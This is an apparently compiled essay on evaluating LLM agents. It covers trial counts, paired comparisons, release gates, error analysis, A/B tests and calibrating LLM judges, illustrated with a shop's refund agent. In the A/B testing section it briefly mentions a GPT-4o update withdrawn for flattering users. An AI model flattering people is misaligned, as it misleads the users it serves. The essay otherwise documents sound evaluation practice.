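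Here *d* is the difference to detect, 0.03, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. *V* is the variance of the difference between one trial of each version. For independent trials, *V* is the sum of the two versions' variances, 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.203. The formula gives about 1,770 trials per version.

Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks is for new agents, where each change tends to have a large effect. With 50 trials per version, a team has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in pass rate from 50% to 76%. Mature agents improve by smaller steps, so they need much larger evals.

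### Comparing versions on the same tasks

A cheaper way to detect small differences is to give both versions the same tasks and compare them task by task. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance. If a task is hard for the old version, it is usually hard for the new one as well, so much of the luck in choosing tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out. In the formula, the variance of the difference becomes:

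V = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is larger when the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

Suppose the shop now has 200 tone tasks. The old version passes 180 (90%) and the new one passes 172 (86%). If the shop compares only the totals, the 4-point drop has a margin of error of more than 6 points either way, so it could be chance. But suppose the shop compares results task by task and finds that the new version failed 9 tasks the old one passed, and passed 1 the old one failed. The interval for the drop then narrows to between 1 and 7 points, which is fairly good evidence that the new version is worse. If those counts had been 24 and 16, the totals would be the same, but the interval would run from a 10-point drop to a 2-point gain.

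Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the benefit of pairing across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most evals, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score, which is half what it would be without pairing. At that ratio, the shop would need about 890 tasks instead of 1,770 to tell 90% from 87%. Running each task many times and averaging the results helps further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from evals that grade answers for correctness, so the halving may not hold for scores of qualities like tone.

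### What repeated trials can and can't do

Averaging helps because the error in a score has two sources. The agent may do better or worse on a given task from one trial to the next, and the team may have happened to choose easy or hard tasks. With *n* tasks and *K* trials of each, Miller writes the variance of the average score as:

(variance between tasks + variance within a task / K) / n

More trials shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. Running four trials per task instead of one halves the variance of the score, but no number of trials can reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction has to come from adding tasks.

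Repeated trials of one task are therefore not independent evidence about the agent's performance on other tasks. Suppose the shop runs 50 tasks five times each and gets a pass rate of 90%. Treating the 250 results as independent gives a margin of error of under 4 points. But if each task either always passes or always fails, the four extra trials add no information and the margin is still about 8 points. The usual remedy is to average each task's trials and calculate the standard error from the 50 averages.

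The same mistake can happen with tasks that are only similar, such as five rewordings of the complaint about the mug. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error. Errors like this seem common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical LLM evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

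Trials can also fail together because they share an environment. If a server runs out of memory, twenty trials may fail at once for a reason unrelated to the agent. Resetting the environment before every run, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends, helps prevent such failures.

How much of this a team needs depends on what it wants to know. If the question is only whether the agent still handles the payment timeout and 49 other specific cases, those cases are the whole population, and repeated trials can answer it. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement on their fixed set of 500 tasks would take about 9 full runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Those figures don't account for chance in which tasks were chosen, so they don't show how many runs would establish that an agent is better at fixing bugs in general.

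### The reply from flaky tests

Ordinary tests aren't perfectly repeatable either. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, often because of timing or an unreliable connection. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree, and that about 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Google also found that larger tests are more likely to be flaky, and an agent eval is a large test.

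Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) argues that all real tests are flaky to some extent, so engineers should ask how flaky a test is. Programmers who test machine-learning code already write assertions about measured quality, such as requiring a score above some threshold. Dutta, Shi and Misailovic point out in *FLEX* that choosing the threshold is hard and that a bad choice makes the test flaky. A defender of the unit-test view can fairly conclude that unit tests can include statistics.

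I find the scale of the problem different, though.

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) found that fewer than 1% of 876,186 tests were flaky. By contrast, half the AgentLens scenarios gave mixed results. Rerunning the test, the usual remedy for flakiness, also suits agents badly. Many programmers rerun a failed test and accept a single pass, which can hide real bugs. Google lets engineers mark a test as flaky so that it fails only after three failures in a row, which amounts to grading by pass@3. If the refund agent sent a false confirmation in half of all payment timeouts, `test_payment_timeout` would still pass under Google's rule 87.5% of the time.

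### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that blocks a change if the results are too poor. The simplest gate requires every task to pass once, as in an ordinary test suite. With 50 regression tasks that each pass 99% of the time, that gate would block about 39% of harmless changes. A gate can instead require a minimum pass rate:

```python
def test_mug_refund_rate():
    runs = [run_agent("My mug arrived broken.", ORDERS) for _ in range(50)]
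    passed = sum(run.refunds == [("mug", 40)] for run in runs)
    assert passed >= 45
```

This looks like a reasonable way to demand 90%, but an agent whose true rate is exactly 90% fails it 38% of the time. Lowering the bar reduces these false alarms and lets more bad versions through:

| Passes required | False alarms, if the true rate is 90% | Missed regressions, if the true rate has fallen to 80% |
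|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 38% | 5% |
| 42 of 50 | 6% | 31% |
| 173 of 200 | 4% | 1% |

Only more trials reduce both false alarms and missed regressions. False alarms also add up across gates. If a team has 20 independent gates that each raise a false alarm 6% of the time, about 70% of releases will trigger at least one false alarm. The team can make each gate less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but then it needs more trials to catch the same regressions.

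*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a gate with three possible results. The agent passes if its whole confidence interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a required rate of 85%, 45 passes in 50 trials are inconclusive because the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, and 90 passes in 100 are still inconclusive. An agent that keeps passing 90% of its trials needs around 200 of them to pass the gate. An inconclusive result reflects the uncertainty better than a forced yes or no, but someone still has to decide whether to release the agent.

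The cost can be prohibitive. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 trials of each of 50 scenarios, at $5 to $15 per run for a complex agent, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. A sequential test can reduce this cost by updating the evidence after every trial and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. It needs about 54 trials on average to tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% pass rate with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. The team has to set the stopping rule in advance, because rerunning an ordinary test until it passes would let far too many bad versions through.

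Some failures are too serious for a 90% threshold. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes running each case three to five times and counting it as passed only if every trial succeeds. All cases that test safety rules must pass, while a pass rate such as 95% is enough for other rules. But an agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs on some case will still pass all five trials 77% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the agent wrongly refunds the kettle less than 1% of the time, the shop would need about 300 trials without a failure. A price check in the refund tool would guard against this with less effort.

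## The case for relying on real use and human judgement

A team that runs the kettle task 300 times without a failure still learns little about how the agent will handle a customer who asks whether she can return a mug after her dog chewed the box. O'Reilly's *Evals Are NOT All You Need* uses a similar question to argue that real users will surprise any team, however many examples it prepares. Customers put two problems in one message, mix languages and refer to earlier conversations, and they ask different things in the sixth month than in the first. An agent that succeeds in 95% of 5,000 daily conversations still fails 250 times a day, and some of those failures will match no task in the suite. Some developers therefore put most of their effort into watching real use and keep few prepared tests.

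### The dispute of September 2025

This view was aired most prominently in September 2025, when developers argued about evals on Twitter over a weekend. *Any model in your CLI*, from the newsletter Ben's Bites, collected the main posts. Several of the people who wrote them sold products that stood to gain from one answer or the other.

Alex Reibman ran AgentOps, a startup that had raised money to sell evals. In *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, Reibman argued that most teams need "logging, QA, and taste" instead of evals. (QA, or quality assurance, means having people check the product.) In Reibman's view, vendors can sell dashboards and generic scores such as "factuality" but know nothing about what a good result looks like in a customer's product. Reibman ends the post by announcing a satirical evals feature for AgentOps, guaranteed to be almost entirely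 useless.

One of Reibman's own examples weakens the claim in his title. A consumer-goods company wanted to ask simulated shoppers about new products instead of surveying people. To check whether this worked, Reibman proposed asking both groups the same questions and comparing their answers using a standard statistical test, which needs only a spreadsheet. That is a good eval, and Reibman mostly objects to buying evals, though he also doubts that scores can capture quality. He imagines a video-editing company that hires experienced editors to rank its output and finds that they all disagree.

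*The Return of the Eval* gives another reason for the frustration. Teams had spent weeks labelling examples by hand, and then a better reasoning model made the failures disappear overnight.

In *Are evals dead?*, Chaves sorted the complaints about evals. Chaves works at LangWatch, which sells evaluation tools, but agreed that ready-made scores for qualities like "helpfulness" are useless and that no team can outsource the judgement of its own product. Some critics made the more interesting claim that the best products have no evals at all, usually citing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

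### Developers as their own users

On Lenny's Podcast (2025), the host recalled a senior Claude Code engineer saying on another show that the team doesn't do evals and just goes by "vibes", meaning that they use the product and see whether it feels right. Anthropic, however, says that the team began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users and added evals later. Feedback was enough to get the product started, but as it grew, the team added evals for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, and then for harder ones such as over-engineering.

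Shankar replied that an expert who uses a product every day, and changes it based on what they notice, is already evaluating it. Ben's Bites compared "we don't do evals" to a science-fiction film that claims to have no computer graphics. On the podcast, Shankar added that Claude Code uses models that Anthropic had already tested on many coding benchmarks. She also guessed that the team tracks usage and collects complaints from colleagues, though she said she didn't know.

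This reply makes part of the dispute about the definition of "eval", because if all attentive use counts as one, hardly anyone skips evals. Chaves more usefully asks whether a team should write its evals down. Writing them down lets the team rerun the same test after every change, which it can't do with an impression.

Chaves thinks coding agents can do without written evals for reasons that rarely apply elsewhere. AI companies can train models heavily on code because a computer can check the result. The agents are meant for any codebase, so their makers have no private rules to test. Programmers read the output and complain loudly when it's bad, and most mistakes are easy to correct. Husain made the related point on the podcast that the developer of a coding agent is also an expert user who works with it all day.

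The refund agent has almost none of these advantages. Its developers aren't its customers, a customer who gets a wrong refusal may not know the policy well enough to object, and a wrong refund costs money. Shankar gives the example of doctors, who don't want to spend their day getting bad advice from an unfinished product. Husain warns that many teams say they use their own product but don't use it hard enough to learn much.

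The shop's developers can still use the shop themselves. In *Walking around the app*, Boykis (2025) says that the developers of any serious AI product should at least test its live outputs every day. She calls testing before release a luxury, worth having if a team has the time and tools. She also wants developers to try the search bar, sign up as a new user and check the payment page on different devices. A developer who did this at the shop might find that the button for reaching a person does nothing, which an eval of the agent alone would not reveal.

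In *Stop overbuilding evals* (2025), softwaredoug, a blogger with 12 years' experience in search, similarly advises developers to release early behind feature flags, which turn a change on or off for live users. The post then recommends reviewing the results systematically by eye before building numerical scores.

These habits catch frequent problems. If the agent falsely confirms 1% of refunds, a developer who requests one refund a day has a 74% chance of seeing no false confirmations in 30 days (0.99^30).

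### Error analysis on the refund agent

Reading many real conversations finds more than a daily visit does. Husain and Shankar teach a routine for this called error analysis. They adapted it from qualitative research and consider it the most important part of evals. In their projects, they spend 60 to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation combined.

The person reading the traces should know the customers well, so the shop might choose its support manager. She draws eight traces at random and reads each from the beginning. At the first fault, she writes a plain note about it and moves on to the next trace. She has no checklist, because reviewers ticking boxes overlook problems that aren't on the list. After reading all eight, she sorts the notes into groups.

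| Trace | Note on the first fault | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passed the kettle refund to a person but didn't say when the customer would hear back | Poor handoff |
| 2 | None | |
| 3 | Payment timed out, but the agent confirmed the refund | False confirmation |
| 4 | Looked up the mug when the customer meant the kettle | Wrong order |
| 5 | Passed the request on without the order number, so the customer had to start again | Poor handoff |
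| 6 | Couldn't say where a replacement was, because it has no tool for tracking deliveries | Missing feature |
| 7 | Customer asked for a person three times before getting one | Poor handoff |
| 8 | None | |

In trace 4, the manager notes only the wrong lookup, because it led to the mistaken refund. She records the missing delivery tool in trace 6 even though the model did nothing wrong, because the customer still left without an answer. She doesn't try to work out causes yet. Husain and Shankar find that people read more traces and write better notes if they wait to do so until they have decided which problems to fix.

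She then counts the failures in each group. Poor handoffs lead with three, and each of the other groups has one. The team decides which checks to write only after this count, and most of the handoff problems don't need an eval. The prompt doesn't mention reply times, so an engineer adds a sentence about them. The harness can attach the order number itself, and an ordinary unit test can cover that. If the agent still resists handing customers over after another change to the prompt, an LLM judge may be worth adding. The false confirmation happened only once, but it's serious and easy to reproduce, so the team adds a test like `test_payment_timeout` straight away. Shankar said on the podcast that she usually ends up with only four to seven LLM judges for a product, because better prompts fix many of the failures.

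Trace 1 shows why Husain and Shankar want people to read outputs before they write detailed criteria. The agent followed the refund policy exactly, and a test written from the policy would have passed it. The manager saw the problem only when she read the conversation as a customer would. Shankar calls this change in standards "criteria drift". In a user study that she and her collaborators began in late 2023, even experienced developers changed their minds about which outputs were good as they read more of them.

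Eight traces are enough to show the method but far too few to rely on. Husain and Shankar recommend starting with about 100 varied traces and reading at least 30 of them without AI help. An AI agent can then search the rest for similar faults, while a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. If the agent starts too early, its suggestions can bias the reader. The reader stops when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure. Between full reviews, Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 traces a week.

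A random sample can still miss rare failures. A fault that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 random traces. The manager is more likely to find such faults if she looks for unusually long conversations or repeated tool calls, but she can then no longer tell from her counts how common each fault is among all customers. Husain and Shankar therefore keep some random traces in every batch.

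### How an A/B test of an agent works

An A/B test can show whether a fix leaves customers better off, whereas error analysis can only show what is going wrong. Suppose the shop has rewritten its handoff instructions. Its software assigns each customer at random to the old agent or the new one, and keeps them with that version if they come back. Before starting, the team chooses a main measure, such as the share of customers who write again about the same order within seven days. It also chooses guardrails, measures that must not get worse, such as the total amount refunded. Because customers are assigned at random, if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, that is good evidence that the new instructions caused the difference.

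The amount of traffic this needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 20% of customers now write again and the shop hopes to cut that to 18%. At the same 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate as before, the sample-size formula gives about 6,030 customers per version. Pairing can't reduce this number, because each customer talks to only one version. A shop with 500 customers a day would need about 24 days to enrol both groups, and another week to see whether the last customers write again. With 5,000 customers a day, enrolment would take less than three days.

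Anthropic says A/B tests take days or weeks, while Raindrop, which sells monitoring for AI agents, promises answers within hours in *Thoughts on Evals*. Its example is a company that sends 1% of its users to a new model. At that rate, the shop with 5,000 customers a day would send 50 a day and need about 58 days to detect the same two-point improvement. But a product with a million daily users would send 10,000 a day, and could detect a doubling in the share of visibly frustrated users, from 5% to 10%, in under an hour. Raindrop's estimate is realistic for large products and large effects, but most shops have fewer users and see smaller effects.

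Raindrop was responding to *A/B testing can't keep up with AI* (Li and Goyal, 2025), which takes the opposite view. Goyal runs Braintrust, which sells evals. Li and Goyal predict that evals will replace most A/B tests, because AI can now write dozens of versions of a feature and a team can score them all with evals instead of waiting weeks to compare two on real users. They would keep A/B tests for questions such as how a slower model affects users, and for parts of a product that don't use AI.

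Raindrop replied that teams build their evals from failures they have already found, so the evals can't reveal new ones. It recommends running about 100 cases as a quick check that nothing is badly broken, then releasing to a small group of users. Neither company gives data for its position, and each recommends what it sells. Evals are clearly the cheaper way to compare 20 prompts, but the comparison is only useful if the scores reflect how the prompts perform with customers.

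Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with it shipping an improvement. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because some other measure, such as crash rate or the length of listening sessions, would get worse, and no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. Spotify therefore uses evals to discard weak ideas and A/B tests to check the rest. These figures cover Spotify's experiments in general, so they don't measure how often an agent passes its evals and then disappoints users, but they show that real use still often surprises a company with plenty of testing experience.

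A/B tests also have drawbacks. Half the customers in an even split may get a worse agent, so the shop shouldn't use one to find out whether the agent respects the $100 limit. The metric can also favor the wrong behavior, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Shankar complains that many teams run A/B tests too early, on problems they have imagined, when they would have found different ones by reading traces for an afternoon.

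The two sides have since moved closer together. Ben Hylak, Raindrop's chief technology officer, now advises teams to keep evals as code and make them look like software tests (AI Engineer, 2026). Raindrop had earlier quoted an engineer at Replit, which makes a coding agent, as saying that eval sets always lag behind what users do. Replit now combines offline and online evaluation and has published its own benchmark, according to Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026).

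### Test suites that change no decisions

*Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026) describes a different problem. By August 2026, teams had built evals as advised, but many had suites that nobody could interpret. A score might rise from 0.71 to 0.74 without anyone knowing what either number meant, and the team would have released the product anyway.

Steve proposes four checks on a suite, and the easiest is to bring back an old bug on purpose. The shop could remove its fix for payment timeouts in a test copy of the agent and rerun the suite. If the results don't change, the suite would miss the same bug in a real release. The other three checks are to compare the LLM judge's verdicts with human ones, involve somebody who knows the field, and name the last decision that changed because of an eval.

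Steve's best example is Teresa Torres, who built an AI coach for people learning to interview customers. The coach kept suggesting vague questions, such as one about a "typical morning routine". An engineer would probably have built an LLM judge to spot them. Torres knew that words like "usually" and "typically" nearly always signal such questions, so she wrote a short code check that caught almost everything human reviewers caught. Her judgement produced a better automatic test, so a team doesn't always have to choose between human judgement and automatic tests.

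*Eval Theatre* has no figures on how many suites are useless. Steve also writes that serious AI products without an eval suite are now uncommon, which doesn't fit well with the best survey of deployed agents.

### What teams with deployed agents do

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied working agents from April to November 2025. They surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and 6 running pilots.

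Only 31 respondents with deployed agents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. The last column gives the Wilson interval for each share, treating the respondents as a random sample:

| Method | Respondents, out of 31 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 23 | 74% | 57% to 86% |
| LLM judge | 16 | 52% | 35% to 68% |
| Rules in code | 13 | 42% | 26% to 59% |

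Human checking was the most common method, but the sample is too small to show whether LLM judges are really more common than rules. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", which overstates this, because respondents didn't choose a main method. Twelve of the 16 who used an LLM judge also used human checking. Some of the interviewed teams send answers to an expert when the judge's confidence is low, and also have people check a random sample of the high-confidence answers.

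"Human checking" also covers both experts judging outputs during development and staff approving each action once the agent is live. For example, one agent suggests how to respond to system failures, and engineers decide whether to act on its suggestions. Their review protects the system from bad suggestions even if nobody scores them, but it works best with agents that stop often. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and about half mainly served the company's own employees.

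Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, one wrote its set from scratch with answers from experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

The study shows that deployed agents often run without a formal eval set, but not that they work better that way. Many of these teams had trouble building tests. Some spent months collecting and labelling data. One has to adapt its agent to each client, so no single set of tasks would suit them all. An insurance agent's mistakes may appear only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. Pan and colleagues list seven teams that relied on expert review while still building their own test sets.

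The sample has other limits. Pan and colleagues began the interviews with contacts at large technology companies and recruited survey respondents through Berkeley events, an online course and professional networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies could decline to take part. Every survey question was optional, which helps explain why so few people answered this one. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

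More recent figures are scarce. Tian Pan's *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone* (2025) cites a LangChain survey in which 52% of organizations ran offline evaluations and 37% ran online ones. Pan dates the survey to 2026, so he must have added it after first publishing the post. LangChain sells tools for both kinds of evaluation. The survey's 52% may be consistent with the 5 in 20 from the interviews, because a team that tries a dozen examples before each release could count as running offline evaluations without having a formal benchmark set.

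The three views of evals differ on five questions. Can an automatic grader distinguish good runs from bad ones? Can simulated users stand in for real ones? Do results before release predict how an agent behaves afterwards? Can a recorded run show why an agent failed? What does live monitoring catch and miss, and what does it cost?

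## Whether an automatic grader can tell a good run from a bad one

A unit test needs somebody to state the right answer. For `route_refund(amount=140)` that's easy, because the shop's policy sends every refund above $100 to a person. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding one. Ordinary programs have this problem too, since nobody can look up the right output for a simulation of how a new bridge will sway in the wind. Programmers instead compare the program with an older one they trust, or check a property that every right answer must have. A sorted list, for instance, must be in order and contain the same items as the original.

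Agents are harder to grade automatically because one request can have many acceptable responses. The customer whose dog chewed the box might deserve a refund, an exchange or a polite refusal, and the agent could word each in thousands of ways. A code check compares the run with a value or rule written beforehand, so it works only where one exists. An outcome check compares the state of the environment in the same way and ignores the wording. An LLM judge needs only written criteria, but its verdict may be wrong, so somebody has to check the judge as well.

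### Grading the outcome or the path

Anthropic generally prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. It also suggests giving partial credit, since a support agent that verifies the customer and identifies the problem but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

However, a bad process can still produce the right outcome. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested graders on a simulated support desk much like the shop's. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or pass the case to a person, and then reply. Mohammadi took runs of a fixed script that handles every case correctly and made copies with one fault each, such as a skipped eligibility check or a wrong refund amount. This gave 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, all with known labels.

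In 175 of the 300 faulty runs, the case still ended with the right refund or handoff. A check of the final state would miss all of these and catch the other 125. A skipped eligibility check is a fault even if the customer was eligible, because the next customer may not be. Mohammadi chose the mix of faults, so these numbers don't measure how often real agents commit these faults.

Checks on the path have the opposite weakness. Mohammadi's eight-rule checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. In one of the missed types, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. An extra rule requiring a set sequence of tools caught all 50 of those faults. But when a language model ran the desk 60 times, the extra rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed. The shop should therefore require only the essential steps, such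 as verifying the customer before paying.

Code can rarely grade every step of a long run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, uses an LLM judge to grade each step. The judge identifies the subgoal the agent is pursuing, decides whether it is feasible at that point, and labels whether the agent made progress on it or completed it. Those labels can show how far a failed run got, which a check of the final state can't.

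### Building an LLM judge

Husain and Shankar recommend using a separate LLM judge for each type of failure, with a verdict of pass or fail. They advise against asking a judge to rate each conversation's quality from 1 to 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to pick the middle to avoid a hard decision. A judge that looks for many kinds of error at once is also difficult to match to human labels.

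The shop's error analysis found that the agent often hands customers over badly. One judge could check a single part of that:

```text
Read this conversation, in which a support agent passed
a customer's request to a person.

The grader returns PASS if the agent told the customer when to expect a reply, FAIL if it did not, and UNKNOWN if part of the conversation is missing.

Explain your reasoning, then give the verdict.
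```

The "unknown" option follows advice from Anthropic, which recommends giving the judge a way out so that it doesn't invent an answer.

The support manager then labels real handoffs as pass or fail. Husain and Shankar suggest 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure, divided into three sets. With 200 conversations, about 30 could go into a training set, whose examples may appear in the judge's prompt. Another 85 form a development set. The developer runs the judge on these, reads the cases where it disagrees with the manager, and revises the prompt. After many revisions, the prompt may suit those 85 conversations better than others. The developer therefore holds out the last 85 as a test set and uses them only after the prompt is final.

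Each of the two larger sets should ideally contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails. If a failure is rare, the team has to search for bad examples.

Even with a well-worded prompt, a judge may disagree with the human labels because it lacks evidence it needs, such as the payment system's response. But giving every judge the full trace can make it less accurate, so Husain and Shankar recommend supplying only the parts relevant to the failure and testing each choice against the labels. They suggest starting with the most capable model available, then trying cheaper ones and measuring how much accuracy is lost. They also think the agent and its judge can usually use the same model. Models can favor their own output, but a comparison with human labels should show whether that matters for a narrow question.

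### Precision and recall

How often a judge agrees with the expert is a misleading score when failures are rare. Suppose the expert marks 50 of an agent's 1,000 runs as bad. A judge that passes every run agrees with the expert 95% of the time but catches none of the bad runs. A judge that catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones is more useful, but it agrees with the expert only about 94% of the time.

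| | Passes everything | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught, out of 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Good runs wrongly flagged, out of 950 | 0 | 47.5 on average |
| Agreement with the expert | 95% | 94% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 46% |

The useless judge has the higher agreement. Recall is the share of bad runs that a judge flags, which for the other judge is 40 out of 50. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, which for that judge is 40 out of about 88, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. That may be fine if the manager reads the flagged conversations herself, because she finds 40 bad runs by reading about 88 conversations instead of 1,000. But if the shop automatically withheld every flagged reply, most of the withheld replies would be good.

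Precision also depends on how common bad runs are. On a test set of 500 good and 500 bad runs, the same judge would catch 400 and raise 25 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. A team that measured precision on such a balanced set would be badly disappointed in production. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the mix in this way, so Husain and Shankar recommend tracking those two. (They express the false-alarm rate as its complement, the true negative rate, which is 95% here.)

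Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each flagged runs at random, but at their usual rate. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and the other judge has a kappa of about 0.55.

### Correcting the failure rate

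The better judge flags 8.75% of runs, although only 5% are bad. If the team knows the judge's recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*, it can work back to the true failure rate *π*. The flagged share comes from both bad and good runs:

flagged share = πR + (1 − π)F

Solving for *π* gives:

π = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

Here that is (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

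The correction depends on accurate estimates of *R* and *F*. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 2 of the 40 good conversations in a test set. The measured false-alarm rate is 5%, but its 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. With a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, the corrected failure rate would be about 9%. With any false-alarm rate above 8.75%, the formula would give a negative number. A test set the size Husain and Shankar suggest is therefore large enough to reject a bad judge but too small to estimate the rate of a rare failure.

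With 1,000 labelled good runs and 50 false alarms, the interval for *F* narrows to between 3.8% and 6.5%, and the corrected rate to between about 3% and 6.5%, ignoring any error in the recall. But an expert who labelled 1,000 random runs could estimate the failure rate about as well without a judge. The labels are more useful when the team uses the same judge on later batches, provided its error rates stay the same. A new version of the agent may fail in different ways, so the team should label a fresh sample after a major change.

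If a grader flags good and bad runs at the same rate, *R* − *F* is zero and no correction can fix its results. A grader that never flags anything is one example.

### Studies of LLM judges on agent runs

On benchmarks, LLM judges often agree closely with people. *iPrefBench* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 100 runs by phone agents and found 95.7% agreement on individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge that scored each subgoal separately reached kappas between 0.84 and 0.92, though these are somewhat inflated because the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

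*iOSWorld* (2026) found lower but still substantial agreement between its judge and each of four annotators on 128 runs by a phone agent, with kappas of at least 0.64. Larger judges did no better, and one based on GPT-5.4 rejected far too many runs that people had passed, so a team can't assume a stronger model will make a better judge.

These benchmarks mostly test whether the judge applies given criteria as a person would. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts received the same instructions and evidence as the judge but did not see its verdicts, which makes the comparison especially fair. But if the instructions omit something customers care about, the experts and the judge can agree perfectly and still miss it.

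Mohammadi's support desk gives a stricter test because the faults are known. The judges were small models that ran on one workstation. The first two rows use the same model, Qwen 2.5 14B, and the third uses Llama 3.1 8B:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision if 5% of runs were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | 9% |
| Sees and checks every step | 86% | 0% | 55% to 100% |
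| Sees and checks every step, smaller model | 99% | 100% | 5% |

The smallest model had the best recall because it flagged almost everything. The second judge's range is wide because zero false alarms in 100 clean runs is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the clean version, so the judge that saw only the reply could not tell the two apart. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the type of fault, and it flagged the clean versions just as often. A developer who looked only at recall would have thought the judge was detecting faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching clean runs from recall, which gives zero here.

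The judge's instructions mattered, as well as the evidence it was given. When Mohammadi showed a judge every step but asked it only about the reply, this difference was 69 points on those 200 faults. It was 100 points when the prompt told the judge to check each step. A majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost and brought no measurable improvement.

Even the judge that checked every step rarely compared the reply with those steps. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, although no tool call had involved one. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run. Mohammadi used four invented sentences of this kind. The judge caught one of them in all 8 runs and the other three in only 1 of 42. This is a reason to give the refund agent a separate check that compares its closing message with the tool results.

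The results were also weaker on faults that an agent made itself. Mohammadi's rule checker flagged 13 of the 60 runs in which a model handled the desk. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 inserted faults of the same general type. The judge given only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The sample is small, the same model acted as agent and judge, and the checker can't detect every fault. Still, a judge's recall on inserted faults is a poor guide to its recall on real ones.

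Judges that compare two runs may also prefer the longer one, or fail to notice calls to tools that don't exist or calls with wrong arguments. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for these biases by damaging a correct run and checking whether the judge still prefers the original.

### A judge that nobody was listening to

Zhang and colleagues studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns and compared the automatic release gate with a thorough human review. In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems and the gate caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing.

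This terrible performance was mostly the fault of the gate, not the LLM judge. The judge scored whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized the reply, but the gate ignored all three scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the cart or order confirmation, and the judge recorded 113 of these under brand voice because its rubric had no better category. The team could have made the judge much more useful by adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but the size of the improvement is unclear because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the notes were false alarms.

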